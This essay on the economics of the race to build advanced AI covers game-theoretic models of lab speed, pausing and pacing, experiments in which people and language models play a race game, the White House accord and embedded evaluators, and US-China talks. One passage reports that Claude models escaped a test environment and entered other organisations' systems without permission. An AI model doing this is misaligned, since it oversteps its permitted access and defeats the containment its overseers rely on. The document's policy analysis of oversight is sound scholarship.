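The economist Li Gan (2026) applies the problem to companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which follows three laboratories through a "takeoff period". The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, developing more capable models and researching safety. Safety researchers build up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, so a slower takeoff gives them more time before the most powerful systems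 arrive.

When the three laboratories race, they put half their computing power into capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the same pace for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 5.8%.

The 75% is an assumption. Gan took it and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the rewards for speed until the laboratories chose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore can't measure how dangerous a real takeoff would be, but it can show which motives would make companies go that fast.

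Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory accepts it, measuring danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worth taking if it removes at least 0.25% of hazard, which compensates the laboratories for getting their rewards later. A racing laboratory demands about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points are the same compensation for later rewards, and another 0.5 points arise because each laboratory bears only a third of the danger its speed creates. The remaining 7.5 points arise because a laboratory that arrives late is likely to lose the market to the others.

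The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which of the two causes is removed first. If speed no longer helps a laboratory win but each still ignores the danger to the others, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory first takes full account of the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders.

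The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take larger risks for any prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, or 44% on average. The contest is then no longer the main cause.

Laboratories take much greater risks when the prize is larger. In the main version, the prize for commercial leadership is half of the laboratories' combined value. If it is a quarter, racing laboratories put about 8% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. If it is three-quarters, they put everything except a fixed 5% for safety into capability research, and the chance rises to 81%. Making an early arrival half as important to winning has about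 the same effect as halving the prize.

### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its discoveries about capabilities at once. All three would then share one frontier, so nobody could win by going faster. Each laboratory's research would also make the frontier it was using more dangerous, so it would take all of that danger into account. The laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to.

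This is compatible with Armstrong and co-authors' finding that knowledge can be dangerous. Teams in their model know how far ahead a rival is but can't use its work, while Gan's teams have the rival's work and can't fall behind. Real open releases are somewhere in between, because publishing an AI model's weights doesn't reveal all the research behind it. Gan notes that delays and private research would bring back the incentive to race. Published findings would also help foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

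One laboratory that slows down by itself achieves much less. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that a rule for everyone would bring. (Gan thinks the voluntary accord that American companies signed at the White House in September won't slow the race either, because it sets no limit on speed.)

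Even that improvement comes mostly from the cautious laboratory's own restraint. In the model, each of the three laboratories normally creates a third of the danger. If the other two didn't react at all, the cautious laboratory's restraint would still lower the chance of catastrophe to about 61%. Their response to its example lowers the chance by only another four percentage points.

### Where Gan's model breaks down

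If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no reward for speed can make the laboratories choose to spend half their computing power on research. With a nine-month takeoff, a laboratory whose rivals spent half would do better either to almost stop its research or to go as fast as it could. The prize still encourages speed in these cases, but the assumption that laboratories would settle on spending half no longer holds.

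The model also can't reproduce that pace if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and disregard for the other laboratories would already make companies go faster, even without a contest. This is a serious limit, because surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan replies that those estimates cover the risk in general, and that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher. That is reasonable, but the result then depends on a risk that nobody knows.

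Two other assumptions matter as much. The first is that time makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing during the extra months, a delay would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. The second is that computing power doubles every six months however slowly the laboratories go. The common rule sets aside only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, but after 69 months of such growth, that share would be more than three times what the racing laboratories started with. Investors might not pay for so many chips if research had almost stopped.

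The laboratories in Gan's model also pick one pace and keep it. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance. In their model, low risk sustains endless racing, but high risk rules it out.

### Does adding rivals make the race more dangerous?

A large prize also attracts competitors. In the simple contest at the start, with V at 100 and S at 0, a third rival would reduce each rival's spending from 25 to about 22 but raise the total from 50 to 67. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

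*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among competing firms, so extra computing power can't explain any danger that comes with adding a firm. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety. In the model, as the number of firms rises, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

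They also find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained the reasoning to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could be why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. They might also just believe their own company would be more careful than the others.

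Whether giving every firm more resources is dangerous also depends on the number of firms. Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but with few firms they can reduce the risk of disaster, because companies have room to spend on safety as well. With many firms, they increase that risk. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with only a few developers.

Economists haven't settled whether more rivals increase the danger. Mattias Polborn, one of those three authors, had earlier found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) that additional players make everyone less reckless. In his model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The important step is from one player to two, and the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. The results differ because the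 models make different assumptions. More firms increase the danger when each responds by moving money from safety to speed, which seems closer to how AI companies work than a single shared threshold does.

### Rushed science

There is little data on how competition affects safety at AI companies, but there is data on how it affects the care scientists take in structural biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the same protein archive as in their study of scooped scientists, this time to examine the quality of the work. The archive includes objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experimental data can resolve.

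A protein may look important only after someone has solved its structure. To compare important proteins with unimportant ones, Hill and Stein therefore predicted each structure's citations from facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

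The promising projects were 60% more likely to involve a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, but their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average project to about the 24th percentile if quality followed a normal distribution. Scientists therefore did their least careful work on the structures that mattered most to other researchers.

Evidence from Hill and Stein suggests that competition caused a good part of the decline in quality, and that it wasn't just because important proteins are harder to work on. They looked at researchers in structural genomics, whom the US government pays to fill gaps in the archive and who care less about publishing first. About 20% of these researchers' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. The quality of their work declined less on important proteins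 than other scientists' work did. If difficulty were the explanation, it should have declined just as much.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with scientists from several fields, in which they randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who believed a project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. The experiment was a survey, so it measured intentions, but the answers agree with the archive's record of what people did.

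These scientists were rushing for a modest prize. Hill and Stein had found earlier that losing a race harms scientists much less than they expect. A contest can therefore damage quality even when W is low, and an exaggerated idea of W could make the damage worse. In AI development, correcting a rival's beliefs about the prize may help, as may changing the prize itself.

In biology, other teams eventually repaired most of the damage by solving the same protein structures again. Improving a structure usually takes a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. AI developers can also fix many of their mistakes in the next model, but nobody could fix a loss of control that way.

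### A simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 people played a game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they tied.

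Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback depended on how often the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. A player who lost kept the smaller payments from each round, whatever risks they had taken.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People who had avoided risk in a separate gambling task didn't play significantly more safely either.

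The rival's last move mattered more. When a player had just played safe and was level with the rival, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it seemed to reverse for players who had just made an unsafe move. Both results come from analyses the researchers chose after their original predictions failed.

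The rules may explain why higher risks made so little difference, because they greatly reward a player for being very slightly less careful than a careful rival. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who are safe throughout get 59 each, from nine payments of 1 and half of the prize. If one player makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99.

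In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

Players with similar averages could behave very differently. Pham and co-authors sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play, and people showed all of them. GPT-5-nano's games fell almost entirely into three cautious patterns. Claude Opus 5 nearly always played unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it responded to risk far more sharply than people did.

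Instructions had an even larger effect. Telling a model to play as an executive with the boldest attitude to risk, rather than the most cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer's choice of prompt could matter more than which model it uses.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The other models may have understood the game better, but the study doesn't establish that.

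Neither experiment varied the size of the prize, so they can't directly test whether a smaller winner's advantage makes rivals more careful. They also left out the shared catastrophe that is central to the theory, because one player's setback never hurt the other. A better test would vary what the loser gets and let one player's carelessness ruin both players.

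## Can rivals slow down if each would rather stop second?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both men seemed to be in the position Roussel and colleagues call Trust, where each side prefers to pause if it believes the other will.

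In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why such a pause is so hard to arrange. They write about companies, but think their model may also apply to the United States and China.

### When a firm wants to stop

In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. They can then keep selling what they have built.

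Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2%. If its rival has stopped, the firm gains by continuing as long as the chance of disaster in that month is below 2%. If the chance is higher, it does better to stop too. But if the rival is still going, a firm that stops falls behind and may still lose everything in a disaster the rival causes.

Perfect visibility solves this problem. Once the risk is high enough, a firm that stops knows its rival will see that it has stopped and will prefer to stop immediately too. Neither has to rely on the other's goodwill, so in every equilibrium development ends by the time the risk reaches that level.

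The firms may still stop very late. In one of the paper's examples, two firms divide a market. If they always split it evenly, the formulas imply that they stop when the chance that disaster has already struck is 22%. If the firm with better technology gets a larger share, they can keep going until that chance reaches 78%. Neither gains share, because both compete equally hard for the same customers. A larger advantage for the winner can be very dangerous even when rivals see and trust each other perfectly.

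### Waiting for the other firm

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. In their example, racing is so dangerous that both firms would be better off stopping immediately. If the unit of time is a year, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster each year. A firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's development lowers them at a rate of 25%. The table gives the value of each outcome to a firm, in years of its current profits.

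| What happens | News takes two years on average | Six months | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it finds out | 5.5 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.2 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

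Both firms do best if they stop together. But if one has to stop first, each wants it to be the other, because the second to stop builds a lead before it learns that the first has stopped. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which carrying on hurts both sides and each hopes the other will give up first. In this example, each month of waiting carries an 8% chance of disaster.

Faster news of a firm's stopping shortens the wait because it reduces the reward for stopping second. If news is slow enough, a race can go on forever, since a firm that stopped would lose too much before its rival noticed. Here, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years for that to happen. A delay of a few months wouldn't make the race endless, provided both firms understood the danger and each was sure the other did too.

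### How much trust does stopping take?

A firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a perfectly sane developer that thought the danger was imaginary would behave in the same way. Trust, in their model, is the probability that the rival is willing to stop. With an average delay of two years, their formulas give these results:

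| Trust in the rival | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Only an endless race |
| About 9% to 17% | Either an endless race or both firms stopping at once |
| Above about 17% | Each firm is willing to stop first, and an endless race between two willing firms becomes less likely as trust rises |

In this model, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most a 4% chance of racing forever if their trust in each other is 50%. But if either firm will never stop, disaster is certain, no matter how sensibly the other behaves or how much it trusts its rival.

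Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can at first make stopping harder. Take two firms whose trust in each other is only 8%. If news takes three years, they can both stop on a set date, because a firm that kept going to check on its rival would face years of danger before it learned anything. If news takes one year, the period of danger is short enough to make checking worthwhile, so each firm waits for evidence that the other has stopped, and neither stops. If news takes six months, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm can risk going first, knowing that a willing rival will soon follow.

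These trust levels are low only because the example assumes such a high risk of disaster. If the yearly chance of disaster were 45%, a firm would need about 19% trust in its rival before stopping first with a six-month delay, compared with about 8% in the original example. Someone who puts the yearly risk below 45% would need even more trust in a rival before agreeing to stop first.

Slightly better monitoring could therefore lead to worse results for rivals who deeply distrust each other. The model assumes trust is fixed, though, whereas firms that saw each other keep small promises might come to trust each other more. That would make the harmful middle stage shorter or less likely.

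### Slowing down without stopping

Systems that firms have already built could also remain dangerous after development ends. Fudenberg and Koh find that in this case only a growing risk can give a firm reason to stop, because the firm would face a constant risk, however severe, whether or not it stopped.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. In the model, safety research advances at its own steady speed, and there is no danger as long as the AI frontier doesn't get ahead of it. "Pacing" means improving AI only as fast as safety research allows.

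Suppose that at full speed a firm's own development raises its profits by 20% a year and its rival's development lowers them by 10%. Suppose also that safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, and that the yearly risk is constant once the frontier is ahead of safety. Each firm's profits then grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep to the pace of safety research. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so both firms are better off keeping to that pace if the yearly risk is above 5%.

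A firm whose rival always races would lose ten points of growth by halving its own speed, so it has no reason to slow down unless the risk is above 10%. Even then, slowing down helps only if the firm is in the lead, because otherwise its rival would keep advancing the frontier to dangerous levels.

| Speed of safety research | Only racing is stable | Racing and pacing are both stable | Only pacing is stable |
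|---|---|---|---|
| Half the firms' top speed | Risk below 5% a year | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |
| Four-fifths of their top speed | Risk below 2% a year | 2% to 4% | Above 4% |

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other starts racing.

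Faster safety research makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk because firms give up less growth to stay safe. A company that shares its safety findings may therefore make its rivals more willing to slow down, even without an agreement.

Waiting too long can also make pacing unworkable. If the frontier is already far ahead of safety, a firm would have to pause for so long that it would rather keep racing and accept the risk. When one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to give up a lead it worked hard to get, by holding back while the other catches up. The leader may accept this if its lead is small and the danger is high.

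### Hidden progress

Companies know much more about their own unreleased models than their rivals do. In the second paper, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer releases it. A firm that has promised to slow down can race in secret during that time and gain a lead it can keep before its rival responds.

In the first row of the table, if firms discount future profits by 15% a year and hide no progress, pacing can last when the yearly risk is at least 5%. That minimum rises to about 5.5% if models stay hidden for a year, and to about 8.4% if they stay hidden for ten years. Nobody keeps a model secret for ten years, but if AI research sped up tenfold, a company could hide as much progress by keeping one secret for a year.

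The paper probably understates the danger of hidden models, because it assumes that they can't cause a disaster until their developer releases them. A rival's secret model could put everyone at risk while it was still being tested, before anyone outside knew it existed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

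### Calls for a slowdown

In September, Amodei went further than he had in January, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Within days, the heads of other large AI companies joined the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Fudenberg and Koh name Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk among the supporters. They also cite an open letter with more than 1,300 signatures that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

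Public support for slowing down can help when racing and slowing down are both stable outcomes, because each firm's choice then depends on what it expects the others to do. But a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to slow down, so a company's endorsement is weak evidence that it will slow down itself.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. His argument is a good objection to a slowdown that would keep every company in its present position. It is weaker against the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader loses its lead. Anthropic's rivals could therefore judge a proposed slowdown by whether it would leave them free to catch up.

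### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it asks of each company:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
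- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text allows for the measures to be made law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

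The accord does little to meet Fudenberg and Koh's conditions. It doesn't mention how fast companies may go, so nobody can break it by racing. The auditors report to each company's own board, and companies don't have to publish the results. Google could therefore comply fully without learning anything about what OpenAI was training.

Gan expects the accord to leave the race as fast as before, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. Better safety work could lower the risk, but would lower it much more if combined with a common rule on speed. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories use 5% of their computing power for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three had to use 25% for safety, they would put the rest into capability research, and the chance would fall to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to about 4%.

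Gan finds that if the audits instead made safety research more productive, the laboratories would respond by going faster, cancelling 26% to 34% of the gain in safety. Turning the four layers into law wouldn't change this, since companies would still choose their own speed. These figures share the weaknesses of the scenario they come from, but the conclusion that a company can pass an audit and still race doesn't depend on them.

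A stronger agreement could conflict with competition law, which usually stops rivals from agreeing to hold back. Gan notes that even the meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. He thinks authorities could treat an agreement on the pace of research differently from one on prices or output, but he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. Companies that want to slow research together may need a government to permit it or to impose the limit itself.

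### Evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could show its rivals what it is doing by letting an outside evaluator follow its internal research. Two companies have since taken steps toward this. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on October 15, 2026 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

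In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is a bigger change than the accord's audits, because outsiders can see models before release and tell the public about them. But redactions and delays can hide what a rival most needs to know. A full report six months later would be less useful for pacing than one sentence within a week saying whether the company was still within an agreed speed. That sentence wouldn't have to reveal trade secrets. METR now has people inside both companies, so it is well placed to give each this assurance about the other, if both wanted it to.

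For now, METR has no agreed speed to check. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation that might provide one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would take over building their successors. Evaluators and a speed limit would be much more useful together, because an unchecked limit would encourage secret racing and evaluators would have no breach to report without a limit.

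### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments are much further from an agreement than the companies are. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control.

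The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

A channel for incidents could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, and regular contact might build some trust. But these wouldn't let Washington or Beijing check whether the other's companies had slowed down. Neither government has promised to slow down, either, so inspectors would have nothing to verify yet. Inspections would also be harder to arrange between countries than between companies, since each country would fear that the other's inspectors were spies.

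The American lead also makes it harder to agree to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader holds back until the follower catches up. Americans who fear even a brief Chinese lead, as Prasad and Welch do, would be unlikely to welcome an agreement that let China catch up. But under an agreement that preserved the American lead, China would have to accept second place indefinitely. The two countries could therefore both want a slower race and still fail to agree on the gap between them.

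### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that doesn't trust its rival to stop could threaten to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that fear of sabotage would restrain everyone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threatened attacks range from covert interference to strikes on data centres.

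If the threat worked, states would need less trust in one another, because they could force a rival to stop even if it would never do so voluntarily. The threat would also deter racing more strongly than the one in Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, where the only punishment for racing is that the other side races too.

The main objection is that nobody can be sure when to attack. An attempt to build superintelligence may look like ordinary work on the next chatbot, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. Suppose that one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency correctly identifies 90% of those but wrongly accuses 10% of the others. Only about a third of the projects it accuses would be real bids, so most attacks based on its accusations would hit harmless projects. But if a state waited until it was certain, it might act too late.

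Supporters can reply that a state could start with private warnings and minor disruption rather than missiles, and attack more severely only as the evidence grew. A country that feared being attacked by mistake would also have a reason to let others inspect its projects.

This reply is fairly convincing for small acts of sabotage, which do limited damage if the evidence is wrong. But such sabotage causes only a short delay, and a developer that expects it can spread its work across more sites. Anything severe enough to stop a determined developer would require much better evidence, which is hard to get without inspections. If China and the United States would allow those inspections, they could use them to verify an agreed slowdown instead, with far less risk of war.

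## Does competition commit rivals to a single technical path?

A slower race would leave researchers more time to compare different ways of building AI. In a fast race, developers have to pick a technical route before they know where it leads, and they may all pick the same one. If that route disappoints, nobody will have tried the alternatives.

### Why rivals choose the same route

Suppose two companies compete for one prize, and each can try one of two routes. Route A works with probability 0.6 and route B, independently, with probability 0.4. Companies on the same route succeed or fail together, and if both succeed they split the prize. The table shows a company's expected share of the prize.

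| | Rival takes A | Rival takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes A | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Company takes B | 0.28 | 0.20 |

If the rival takes A, a company on B has a 16% chance of being the only one to succeed, which is worth the whole prize, and a 24% chance that both routes work, which is worth half. Its expected share of the prize is 0.28, slightly less than the 0.30 it would get by joining its rival on A. Route A is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies take it. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.60, compared with 0.76 if they took different routes.

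*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) proves a more general version. In its model, two firms choose from a continuous range of projects, and the more alike their projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. A firm that tries something different raises the chance that one will succeed if the other fails. Society benefits from that, but a firm gains nothing from its rival's success, so both choose projects that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin apply the result to their own profession and conclude that academics work on projects that are "far too similar".

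The result holds only if the unusual route is more expensive or less likely to work. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) finds that neither firms nor society prefer similarity for its own sake. In the example, if B worked as often as A, a company that switched to B would expect 0.42 instead of 0.30. A company gains by switching as long as B's chance of success is above about 43%. Below that, both companies choose A, even though having one of them on B would still help.

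The choice also depends on the winner's advantage, W, which has been 1 so far. If W is 0.7, the runner-up gets 0.3 whenever either company succeeds. Assuming a tie gives each company an equal chance of winning, staying on A is then worth 0.39 and switching to B is worth 0.42. Switching is better whenever W is below about 0.89, because a company that tries B and fails can still share in the benefits if A works. Rivals who expect second place to be tolerable therefore have more reason to try a different path.

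Competition can also make research too risky. Dasgupta and Maskin compare a project whose result will fall between 4 and 5 with one whose result will fall between 3 and 6. Both have the same average, but only the best result wins, so a very bad result is no worse for a rival than a narrow defeat. Under fairly broad conditions, rivals choose more risk than is good for society.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, study a related kind of crowding, in which researchers choose among different problems. In their example, one problem is worth 3 and another is worth 1. In each period, a researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. Over two periods, two researchers produce slightly more expected value in total if they start on different problems (2.55) than if they both start on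 the valuable one (2.50). But if one has chosen the valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from taking the less valuable one.

The loss there is tiny. In a larger version with many problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that the best allocation of researchers could be worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. This larger version is more like AI companies choosing between coding assistants and drug discovery than choosing between two designs for AGI. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, add that firms race towards easy but less valuable discoveries. Patents and prizes may not correct this, because they reward the inventions people made without accounting for the ones they could have made instead.

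### The value of waiting

A company that can't reverse an investment has a reason to wait until it knows more. Suppose a factory costs $60 million and will be worth $150 million if a new technology works and nothing if it fails, with even odds. Building now brings an average profit of $15 million. If the company can find out within a year whether the technology works, it can build only if it does, for an average profit of $45 million. Waiting is therefore worth $30 million more, before subtracting the cost of a year's delay.

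If a rival might take the whole market during that year, waiting is the better choice only when the chance of this is below two-thirds. If the company could still make $10 million by coming second, waiting would be better up to a chance of about 86%. If second place were worth more than $15 million, waiting would be better however likely the rival was to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies similar reasoning to the decision to deploy AGI. It compares the payoffs of going first and second at the moment of deployment, without valuing the option to wait. Suppose that deploying lowers a side's payoff by 10, that the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, that an unsafe one lowers each side's payoff by 200, and that the runner-up gains nothing from a safe one. Deploying is then worthwhile in itself only if safe AGI is worth more than 62.5 to the side that deploys it.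 But each side would rather deploy than have its rival do so if safe AGI is worth more than 12.5.

The paper calls the range between those two values the "suicide region", where rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If safe AGI is worth 40, a side expects a payoff of −18 if it deploys and −40 if it lets its rival deploy. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the first threshold without changing the second.

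Sharing the prize narrows the region, which in this example disappears if the runner-up is sure of at least 44% of the value of safe AGI. The paper suggests a windfall clause, a treaty that redistributes the gains. It also proposes requiring developers to deposit a large sum before deployment, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate.

The argument depends on each side being sure that its rival will deploy. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than −18. The paper defends this assumption as a description of a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is taken as given. That may be true of some races, but monitoring could change it. The paper warns, though, that a laggard who could see the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

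Fear of coming second doesn't always make rivals rush, either. The paper describes earlier research by the economist Helen Weeds in which rivals facing enough uncertainty all hold back until one of them moves.

### A reactor for submarines

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the reactor and slow its neutrons. Other designs use heavy water, or graphite and gas. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, writes that light water came to dominate the market despite a reputation for being inferior, largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily.

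The US Navy was the early adopter of light-water reactors. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran its reactor programme, needed a reactor compact enough for a submarine, and USS Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. By then the American government also wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly to keep up with the Soviet Union and Britain. It gave the job to Rickover's team, who adapted a reactor they had been designing for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold a series of light-water plants at fixed prices, taking losses to build the market.

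Engineers learned more about light water from every new plant, while the other designs fell further behind. France, which had built its own gas-cooled reactors, gave them up for light water in 1969. Light water got its start because its reactors were compact, but that mattered little to most later customers, who were building power stations on land.

It's hard to say how much the world lost by settling on light-water reactors, because nobody has spent as much on the alternatives. Britain did persist with gas cooling, but the results were discouraging. Work on the Dungeness B station began in 1965, and it produced no electricity until 1983. Light water may have succeeded partly on merit.

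### Japan's high-definition television

Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, began working on high-definition television soon after the 1964 Tokyo Olympics. Digital systems were then too primitive, so its engineers spent decades perfecting an analogue one, Hi-Vision. NHK spent an estimated $150 million and the electronics industry reportedly spent more than $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Once a Leader in TV Technology, Japan Now Lags in Digital Race*. Regular broadcasts began in 1991. Many people saw the head start as another sign of Japan's strength in electronics, according to the newspaper's *Will Shift to Digital HDTV, Japan Firm Says*.

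The United States had no system to protect. It was still comparing proposals in 1990 when General Instrument, an American company, announced an entirely digital one, and American regulators eventually chose the digital approach. Hart (1999) writes in *Digital Television in Europe and Japan* that this surprised Europe and Japan, which had built partly analogue systems and had expected to sell them in North America.

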